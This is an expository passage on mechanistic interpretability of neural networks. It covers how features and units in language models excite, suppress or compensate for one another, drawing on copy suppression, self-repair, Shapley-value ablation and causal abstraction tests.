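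These groups are not evidence that similar features excite one another, because Ameisen and colleagues preferred groups whose members did so. The effect of one group on another is better evidence, and their arithmetic example provides a comparison between similar and dissimilar targets. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features track the last digits and others track the rough size of the numbers. Both sets are involved in the same calculation, so being active on the same prompt does not distinguish them.

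Inhibiting the features for a last digit of 6 suppressed the later features for last digits and left those for rough size mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for the rough size of an input had the reverse effect. Inhibiting the 6 features changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, and inhibiting the features for the other input's last digit, 9, changed it to 91. The 98 matches what the model would answer if it added the remaining 9 to itself, but the 91 doesn't fit this pattern, since adding 6 to itself would give 92.

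In this example, groups of features excited later features that represent the same aspect of the problem and had little effect on later features that represent another. But the interventions were strong. Ameisen and colleagues set each feature's activity to the negative of its normal value, and chose the range of layers where this most reduced the score of the model's answer. The evidence also comes from a single addition problem, and changing a whole group doesn't show what each feature would do alone.

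### Interference and weighting by co-activation

An attribution graph describes how features interact on a single prompt. To describe how two features interact in general, researchers could use the virtual weight between them, which does not depend on the prompt. But when Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many connected it to features unrelated to games.

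Some of these weights are interference from superposition. In the 256-dimensional stream of the tiny language model described earlier, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from 0 by about 0.06. The model has 4,096 dictionary features, and among that many random directions, the one most aligned with or opposed to a given feature will typically have a cosine of about 0.23 or −0.23. A useful connection with a weight of 0.1 therefore couldn't be distinguished from accidental ones by size alone. Training does little to remove an accidental weight between two features that are never active on the same input, because the weight never affects the model's predictions.

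Training can also leave weights that do a little harm, such as the connection from "IN" to "utions" mentioned earlier. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. But other paths usually outweigh it. Its effect on the model's output probabilities is about a thousand times weaker than that of the token's most effective weights.

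To filter out such weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active its two ends are together. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from source $i$ to target $j$ and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activities, the *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA, is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\;V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the source's average activity, weighting each token by the target's activity on it. TWERA is therefore the source's average contribution through the residual stream when the target is active. It leaves out contributions that pass through attention.

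With features that are either on (1) or off (0), the fraction is simply how often the source is on when the target is. Some invented numbers show what the correction does:

| Target | Virtual weight | Source on when target is on | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated feature, never on with the source | +0.50 | 0% | 0 |
| Feature rarely on with the source | +0.50 | 2% | +0.010 |
| Feature usually on with the source | +0.04 | 90% | +0.036 |
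| Feature the source always switches off | −0.50 | 0% | 0 |

The first row of the table shows interference, which TWERA removes. For the feature that promotes the names of games, the list sorted by TWERA contained many more connections that made sense. But TWERA also reorders the remaining weights. A weight of 0.04 now ranks above one of 0.50, and Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had a high TWERA.

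The last row shows a more serious problem for anyone interested in suppression. A source that reliably switches its target off is never active at the same time as the target, so TWERA gives their connection the same value as an accidental one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA does not handle inhibition well, and that any filter based on co-occurrence will miss features that consistently prevent others from activating.

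The later paper *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* deals with this by computing what the target's activation would have been without the source. It subtracts the source's contribution from the target's sum and applies the activation function to the result. This detects suppression of an inactive target, as zero ablation did in the earlier ReLU example.

TWERA is also unsuitable for testing whether influence depends on similarity. For on/off features, the fraction in its formula is what Balcells and colleagues call necessity, one of their four measures of similarity. If pairs with a high TWERA turned out to respond alike, multiplying by this fraction would have produced at least part of that result.

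### Look-alike features with different effects

TWERA can still help distinguish features that seem the same. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are active when a language model answers the question "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to similar examples involving the colour green, mostly in computer code. They are in similar middle layers, and the words they directly promote are all related to green. But inhibiting one feature changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other leaves it as "Green".

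The two features differ in their strongest downstream connections, ranked by TWERA. The ineffective feature connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, while the effective one connects to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that the ineffective feature should matter when the prompt asks for a hex code. When the question was "What is the hex value of green?", inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A feature that is active on two prompts may therefore have no effect on the answer to one but change the answer to the other.

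To see whether this generalises, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, inhibiting only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. The language model Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates by how likely they were to be the effective one, given different information about them. The score is the *normalised rank* of the correct feature:

$$\frac{\text{rank}-1}{\text{number of candidates}-1}$$

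A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. Opus ranked each group several times with the features in different orders.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Examples that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Examples and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The examples alone were barely better than guessing. Adding the output tokens hardly helped, and adding the downstream features helped more, but the improvement is still modest. In a group of five, guessing would put the correct feature in third place on average. A score of 0.457 corresponds to an average place of about 2.8, and a score of 0.355 to about 2.4. With only ten groups and no margins of error, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary and asks readers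 to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The groups are also unrepresentative, since each was chosen to contain exactly one effective feature. They show that similar features can differ greatly in influence, but not how often they do. This is compatible with the trend in GPT-2 small, where influence rose with similarity on average but varied widely between pairs. Balcells and colleagues measured the effect on a feature in the next layer, while Anthropic measured whether the final answer changed. Both green features could therefore strongly affect their closest matches in the next layer, even though only one changes the answer about grass.

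## Suppression, redundancy and compensation among similar units

The experiments on successive layers found mostly excitation between similar features, but they either ignored the sign of the effect or chose pairs in a way that favoured excitation. Other researchers have looked for suppression directly and found attention heads and neurons whose outputs suppress what they detect. They also found that ablating one unit can have almost no visible effect when other units do a similar job.

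### Copy suppression

One attention head in GPT-2 small mainly lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe how it works on the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", which already appears in the text.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the score of "love", leaving more probability for "war".

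McDougall and colleagues checked steps 2 and 3 in the weights of this head, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero). For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change every token's score if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. In 95.7% of cases, it was the predicted token.

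To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they built a restricted version of it. This version attended only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it kept only the part of the output that lowered the attended token's score. They then compared it with mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

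Here $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values. The restricted head accounted for 76.9% of the effect on ordinary web text and 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where ablation mattered most.

The head reads a direction and writes roughly the opposite one, so it cancels part of what earlier units wrote. But those earlier units excite the head, because it attends more to "love" when they predict it more strongly. An experimenter will therefore find excitation between similar units when recording the head's activity, and suppression when recording the score of "love".

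GPT-2 small has a second copy-suppressing head one layer later, L11H10, and L10H7 reduces its activity. Once L10H7 has lowered the score of "love", L11H10 has less of a prediction to detect. Cutting all the indirect routes out of L10H7 raised the model's loss about twice as much as cutting all of them except the route to L11H10. Without that route, L11H10 evidently suppressed too much. The cut made little difference to the KL divergence, which McDougall and colleagues found surprising. This is one of the clearest cases in a language model of a unit suppressing a later unit that responds to the same thing.

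It is less clear why training produces such heads. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so the head may exist to reduce overconfidence. It may instead correct the model's crude tendency to repeat words and improve calibration as a side effect.

### Neurons that write back what they read

Elhage and colleagues had only a hint that some neurons delete what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, looked for such neurons in 12 more recent models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Neurons in these models have two sets of read weights, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and their activity is a product:

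$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

The first factor is the gate. Swish resembles ReLU but is slightly negative for negative inputs. The Gemma models use a similar function. The neuron then adds $a\,\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{v}$ is its write direction.

If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ have length 1, the neuron changes the stream along the direction it reads by

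$$\mathrm{Swish}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})$$

Suppose the stream's component along that direction is 2 and the gate is at 0.5. A neuron with a cosine of 0.6 raises the component to 2.6, and one with a cosine of −0.6 lowers it to 1.4. Gerstner and Schütze call the first an *enrichment* neuron and the second a *depletion* neuron, and they count a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5.

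In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11, wrote along a direction they read. More than 80% of these neurons were enrichment neurons whose gate reads a different direction from the one they strengthen. Depletion neurons were much rarer and mostly in the last few layers. The older GPT-2 seems to have the opposite arrangement, with depletion neurons mainly in the early layers.

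On this evidence, neurons should mostly excite later neurons that read similar directions, except near the output. But Gerstner and Schütze examined only weights and didn't ablate any neurons, and the cosine doesn't determine the sign of the effect. If the gate in the example falls to −0.2, the enrichment neuron *lowers* the amount from 2 to 1.76. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B that seems to switch in this way. Judged by its weights, it is a depletion neuron for "again", but it strengthens "again" in some contexts where that word is plausible.

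Whole layers show a different pattern from the one these weights suggest. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the cosine between adjacent layers' additions averaged about −0.2. Two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the opposition between adjacent layers. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it.

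Patrawala and colleagues also intervened by multiplying one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 and recording the next layer's response. The opposition grew almost in proportion to the factor, which indicates that the next layer responds to the first. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often restored some of it, especially early in the network.

A layer that opposes the previous layer's contribution can suppress some parts of it and amplify others. Derivatives were used to estimate how the next layer would respond to a small change along each of the 50 directions in which the previous layer's contribution was largest. Together these directions accounted for only a little over 15% of that contribution's variance. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change completely, and +0.5, which adds half as much again.

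The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the network, where enrichment neurons are most common. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and neither study tests an explanation. Negative gates may be part of it. An enrichment neuron with a slightly negative gate would write a little against what it reads. Many gates are probably in this state at any moment, and thousands of small contributions could add up. The analysis of weights also counts every neuron equally, whether or not it is active, while the comparison of layers depends on what they write.

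### Why removing one unit may change nothing

The clearest example of redundancy needs only two units. Let a target compute $y = \max(a, b)$, with $a = b = 1$.

| Intervention | $y$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Set $a$ to 0 | 1 |
| Set $b$ to 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 |
| Raise $a$ to 2 | 2 |

As in the OR arrangement described earlier, ablating either unit alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the whole output. Increasing the activity of one unit, as Chettih and Harvey did with neurons, reveals its influence.

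A network can compute this maximum with one extra ReLU unit, $c$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad y = b + c$$

Normally $c$ is 0. Ablating $a$ changes nothing else, because $b$ was already providing the output. This is plain redundancy. Ablating $b$ causes $c$ to rise from 0 to 1 and replace it, which is compensation. The output is the same in both cases, so only a recording of $c$ shows that $b$ had been suppressing a unit that could replace it.

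Ablating a single unit can also have little effect because many units each contribute a small share. If 1,000 units each add 0.001 to a target, removing one lowers the target by 0.1%. This correctly measures the unit's contribution, and the 1,000 effects add up to the total. In the max example, the two single effects add up to zero, but the joint effect is 1.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a unit in a 125-million-parameter language model that distinguishes common function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating this unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in the probability of the correct token. But removing the whole function-word direction from the first layer's output, which takes away every unit's contribution to it, harmed predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same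 length. The corresponding ratio for a unit that marks sentence boundaries was 228.

About a quarter of the parameters in each of the model's feedforward layers belong to units that compute explicit logical operations, and the rest belong to ordinary units. Each pair of logical units squashes two sums to values $A$ and $B$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $AB$ ("A and B") and $A(1-B)$ ("A and not B"). Ordinary transformers lack these logical units, so they may divide up their features differently.

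The ratio of 148 is also easy to overinterpret, because it doesn't give the size of either effect. In a stream with 768 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/768 of the variance. If the effect of removing a direction were proportional to the variance removed, any direction with about a fifth of the variance would produce the same ratio, whatever it represented. A comparison with other high-variance directions would be more informative. The tiny effect of the single unit could mean either that other units back it up or that it contributes only a small share.

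Removing whole blocks gives better evidence of redundancy in this model. When Oskin ablated the logical units one layer at a time, the increases in loss added up to about 3.5 nats. Ablating them in all layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, so some layers had evidently been compensating for others.

Redundancy probably biases the relation between influence and similarity, because units that respond to the same feature are the most likely to substitute for one another. If a target receives the same information from five similar sources and a different signal from one dissimilar source, ablating each source alone could make the dissimilar one appear the most influential. In Gemma-2-2B, removing one of several matching features affected the target less than removing a target's only match.

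### Self-repair

Compensation in language models is usually called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time and found that another layer partly compensated. They also found that late feedforward layers lower the score of the model's most likely token. Both effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, which encourages networks to learn backups.

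Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct effect on that score:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have restored 0.3.

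For many late attention heads in several model families, later parts of the network partly compensated when the head was removed. This self-repair varied greatly, even for the same head from one token to the next. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single simple explanation.

Some of it involves no other unit taking over. Before the model calculates its output scores, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

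$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. It strengthens all remaining contributions in the same proportion, whatever feature they represent. But similarity still affects the size of the repair, because removing a head shortens the stream most when the head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream.

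Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally erase some of what earlier units wrote. When the head's output is missing, they have less to erase. On any one prompt, only a few neurons produce most of this effect, and which ones do varies by prompt.

Copy suppression works in the same way. McDougall and colleagues studied it in the indirect object task, where the earlier example about John and Mary should end with "Mary". They ablated the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, called name movers, and recorded how each later head's contribution to the answer changed. Heads L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the total repair, because they suppressed "Mary" less after the ablation.

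Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little while the name movers are intact. The name movers have opposite influences on the two groups:

| Later heads | Effect of the name movers on their attention to "Mary" | What they write when they attend to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppressing | Raise it | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup | Lower it | Raise the score of "Mary" |

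Ablating the name movers therefore raises the score of "Mary" through both groups, but the name movers normally suppress only the backup heads, which do the same job. They do this by reducing those heads' attention to the name. The copy-suppressing heads become less active when the name movers are ablated. Self-repair at the output thus doesn't indicate whether the ablated unit excited or suppressed the units that compensated for it.

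Researchers still only partly understand how the name movers suppress the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction for "Mary" from the name movers' output to these heads, and most of the heads changed little, so other information in that output must control them.

### Does anything switch on after the damage?

The copy-suppressing heads were already working against the answer before the ablation, although the word *repair* suggests a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that already exists. They tested this in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact.

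In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied this core signal gradually instead of deleting it. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1, the core neurons have their normal activity. At −1 they have their activity on the opposite statement, and at 0 they are halfway between. For each of 81 later neurons and directions, they measured how much it contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. A straight line described most of the results:

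$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Lines fitted to the units' contributions at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, whereas a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, meaning that they opposed the core's signal. In Gemma, one such neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the core's signal weakened and then reversed.

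A negative slope again describes the effect on the *verdict*. It doesn't show that the core lowers the later unit's activity, since the core could instead excite a unit that writes the opposite answer. The 52 to 16 ratio is specific to this sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They had no comparison group of units that write unrelated words, so the experiment cannot show whether similarity made opposition more likely.

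In each model, units whose read weights were closer to the core's write direction tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But this alignment measures the connection itself rather than an independent similarity, and it predicted only the size of the slope.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far less than the earlier figure of 30%. However, the interventions differ, and replacing a neuron's activity with its value on the opposite statement does not necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm the way removing a head does. The result also comes from one task, with the verdict read from a single token.

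Newer results from Pythia-410M suggest that backup heads and copy-suppression heads respond through different routes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads (heads that copy information from earlier in the text) one after another. The backup response grew, while copy suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth removal. The paper then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads, which weakened copy suppression but barely changed the backup heads. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to the missing heads through intermediate units, so measuring only direct effects would miss their response.

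### Removing several units at once

The obvious remedy for redundancy is to ablate units in combination. For two units, let $v(S)$ be the target's value when only the units in set $S$ are intact. Their interaction is

$$v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

In the max example, the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and the negative sign indicates redundancy. If the target needed both units, the interaction would be $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$.

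With more units, there has to be a rule for dividing the joint effect among them. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a unit's contribution over every order in which the units could be added. For unit $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ units,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the max example, whichever unit is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Each unit is first in half of the orderings, so both have a Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values sum to the full output. Both units also get 0.5 when the output requires both units. The Shapley values therefore show that both units matter, but distinguishing redundancy from cooperation still requires the interaction between them.

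In *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2021) ablated parts of a small network that plays a classic arcade game, both singly and in combination. They used an artificial network because nobody knows the true contribution of each part of a brain, which makes it hard to check methods for analysing brain damage. They ablated every unit and connection singly, then sampled from all possible combinations, and calculated interactions between pairs. Single ablations gave a biased picture of what each part contributed and missed important details that the combinations revealed. Since this happened even in a small network, single ablations are unlikely to be reliable in larger ones.

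*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to contributions that change over time. As the title indicates, later parts of a network can transform a unit's signal so that the unit's activity does not reflect its contribution. Two units with similar activity may therefore contribute differently.

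The main obstacle to computing Shapley values is the number of network runs required. A set of $n$ units has $2^n$ combinations, about a million for 20 units and more than $10^{154}$ for 512. Researchers can estimate the values by removing units one at a time in random orders, but 1,000 orders of 512 units would still take about half a million runs for each input. When researchers measure a unit's contribution this way, half of the other units are also missing on average, so many measurements come from a badly damaged network that may behave quite unlike the intact one.

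An option that needs fewer runs is to remove the units already known to matter and then look for the ones that take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much each remaining head's importance grows after this removal. In the max example, ablating $a$ has no effect while $b$ is intact and an effect of 1 once $b$ is gone. To check the method, the researchers held each head at a fixed value, so that it could not respond to the removal, and measured how much of the compensation disappeared. The two measures were positively correlated in 11 of 12 tests, which covered four groups of heads with different functions. The number of runs grows with the number of heads rather than doubling with each one. But the method starts from a group that someone has already identified, and two redundant units that each appear unimportant would not be in that group.

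## Telling causal structure from correlational structure

Redundancy can hide an influence that exists. A shared input does the reverse and can make one unit appear to drive another when it has no effect on it. The simplest case needs three units. Units $a$ and $b$ both copy the input $x$, and a later unit $c$ reads only $a$:

$$a = x, \qquad b = x, \qquad c = a$$

On every input, $b$ equals $c$, so their signal correlation is 1. Here is what happens when $x = 2$:

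| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set $b$ to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Set $a$ to 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Changing $b$ does nothing to $c$, and one changed run is enough to show it.

No amount of recording would show how much $a$ and $b$ each influence $c$, because $a = b$ on every input. In the regression $c = \beta_a a + \beta_b b$, every pair of coefficients that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, such as 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. If the experimenter had not recorded $a$, the regression would give $b$ a coefficient of 1, and nothing in the data would look wrong.

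Exact copies are probably rare in real networks, and if $a$ and $b$ differ even slightly, a regression can in principle separate their effects on $c$. But if their correlation is 0.99 and $c$ also has other inputs, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about 50 times what it would be for uncorrelated units. The estimates are also correct only if the experimenter recorded every relevant unit and the relation is close to linear.

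One unit can also influence another without being correlated with it. If $c = a - b + n$, where $n$ is unrelated to $x$, the contributions of $a$ and $b$ cancel on every input. The correlation between $a$ and $c$ is then zero, but raising $a$ by 1 raises $c$ by 1.

Neuroscientists call statistical dependence between the activity of two neurons or regions *functional connectivity*, and the influence that one has on the other *effective connectivity*. In the three-unit network, $b$ and $c$ have perfect functional connectivity but no effective connectivity from $b$ to $c$. Chettih and Harvey's signal and noise correlations are measures of functional connectivity, while their influence metric is a measure of effective connectivity. Researchers studying the human brain often can't stimulate chosen cells, so they estimate effective connectivity by fitting the recordings with a model of which regions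 drive which. With two regions like $a$ and $b$, the model's assumptions would determine the answer.

The problem also occurs in language models. Researchers have used GPT-4 to describe what the neurons of GPT-2 XL respond to. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a later check of those descriptions, which found that activations can correlate strongly with a concept but have little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that use the concept.

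### Checks on a single influence

An intervention rules out a shared input as the explanation for the measured effect, because both runs use the same input. The effect can still mislead, so an experimenter needs further checks before claiming that one unit influences another.

A matched control helps show whether an effect is specific to one feature, because a large enough change to almost any unit will disturb much of what comes after it. Suppose that ablating a feature changes the residual stream by a vector of length 10 and lowers a target by 2. If ablations of the same size on other features typically raise or lower the target by 1.8, the drop of 2 is weak evidence that this feature has a specific effect on the target.

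To test whether influence depends on similarity, the controls should be units that are dissimilar to the target but equally active, in the same layer, and with write weights of similar length. Without them, influence could appear to rise with similarity only because the similar units were more active. The experiment by Laptev and colleagues lacked such controls. Random directions of equal length are easier to produce than matched units but make a weaker control. A network's activations often vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so later layers may hardly respond to a random one, and almost any real feature would then look influential by comparison.

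**Direct and mediated effects.** If measurements show that unit A influences unit B and that B influences unit C, A still may not influence C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, which causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so survival does not depend on it.

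The same happens in a network if A excites B and B excites C, but A also directly inhibits C by exactly enough to cancel the excitation through B. Raising A then does not change C, even though C depends on B and B depends on A. This is an extreme case of the opposing direct and indirect effects described earlier.

If A influences B and B influences C, it is safe to infer that A influences C when A can drive B to every value B takes and every route from A to C runs through B. Mueller considers this unlikely for single neurons, heads or dictionary features. One layer of 1,000 units between A and C gives 1,000 two-step routes, and two such layers give a million three-step routes. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow in a causal graph as a claim about only the two units it joins.

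Local claims can still be informative, but researchers miss them if they only look for units that affect the output. Marks and colleagues found a dictionary feature in Pythia-70M that promotes the next item in a list. Nothing fed into it in their graph, because they had chosen units by their effect on the model's answer. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activity as the target, and the new graph showed influence between related features that the original choice of target had hidden. One chain started with features for particular numbers in the first layer, then went through features for sequences of numbers and for increasing sequences to the list feature. A second chain went from features for commas in general to features for commas in lists of numbers.

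The experimenter also has to check whether any input could produce the changed state. In the three-unit network, $a$ and $b$ are equal on every input, so no input produces the combination of $b$ at 0 and $a$ at 2, even though 0 is an ordinary value for $b$. This problem is unavoidable because separating the two units means breaking the correlation between them.

Copying a unit's activity from one input into another can produce a combination of activities that doesn't occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this first for two units whose natural activities fill a circle of radius $r$. Suppose one input produces activities $(r, 0)$ relative to the centre and another produces $(0, r)$. Copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the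 circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The same happens with every other shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, where each unit's range is independent of the others.

Grant and colleagues then measured three popular kinds of intervention in real models: shifts along an average difference, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swaps of learned subspaces. In each case, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Some published experiments probably move activations even further, since they multiply a feature's activity by up to 15.

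Leaving the natural range is harmless if the later computation ignores the difference. Because $c$ gives $b$ a weight of zero, an odd value of $b$ cannot distort a claim about $c$. But suppose the network has one more unit:

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \qquad c = a + g$$

On real inputs $b - a = 0$, so $g$ is always off and $c$ still equals $a$. With $x = 2$, setting $b$ to 0 or 3 leaves $c$ at 2, but setting it to 5 switches $g$ on and raises $c$ to 4. This last change does excite $c$, but it would be wrong to conclude that $b$ excites $c$ when the network runs normally.

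Testing several sizes of change would expose this case, because the effect disappears when the change is small. For learned interventions, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty during the search to keep the changed activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. They call it an initial step and stress that the harm from divergence depends on the claim. An unnatural value that doesn't alter the final answer may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of such dormant routes among the assumptions behind activation patching, and argues that papers should state these assumptions.

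### Tests of a whole hypothesis

Some claims describe a whole mechanism, such as "the network first computes X and then uses it to decide Y". *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when such a description is right. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as finding an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network's low-level details. The algorithm must respond to interventions on its variables in the same way as the network responds to interventions on the matching activations.

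The usual test is the *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. One task asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal:

$$y = \big[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big]$$

The hypothesis is that the network first computes whether the left pair is equal, stores the result in some known set of units, and then compares it with the right pair. Take these two inputs:

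| | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source: D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
| Base with the left result from the source | No | No | **Yes** |

The experimenter runs the network on the base input but overwrites the chosen units with their values from the source. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output "yes", even though it outputs "no" for each input on its own. Units that carried only the final answer would fail this test.

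The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A high score shows that the chosen units play the role of the variable for the inputs and swaps tested. The score needs a baseline, because a swap that does nothing also counts as a match whenever the algorithm's answer stays the same, which could easily be half the time if there are two possible answers.

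A single score can also hide where the hypothesis fails. If the hypothesis holds for 80% of swaps and the network's answers match its predictions by chance on half of the rest, the score is 90%, the same as for a hypothesis that fails on a random tenth of all swaps. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the inputs into a region where swaps behave as predicted and one where they don't, and look for what distinguishes the two.

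The variable may not sit in particular neurons. *Distributed alignment search* looks for it in directions that combine many of them. For one direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, the swap is

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \big(\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\big)\,\mathbf{v}$$

which replaces the base's component along $\mathbf{v}$ with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ alone. Gradient descent adjusts $\mathbf{v}$, or several directions at once, until the network gives the algorithm's answers after the swaps. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the experimenter measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

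*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect alignments on two tasks. In the equality task, the representation of two objects being equal could not be broken down into representations of the individual objects. In the task of deciding whether one word entails another, the apparent representation of entailment could be broken down into representations of which words were present. A variable can therefore align perfectly even when the network is representing something simpler. The original method also requires choosing the number of directions in advance, while a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it.

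*Causal scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about how a network works. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, such a hypothesis implies that some activations can be replaced with their values on other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The experimenter makes all those replacements and checks whether the behaviour changes. Researchers often report the result as the share of performance recovered. If the normal loss is 3.0, fully random replacement raises it to 5.0, and scrubbing gives 3.4, the hypothesis recovers 80%.

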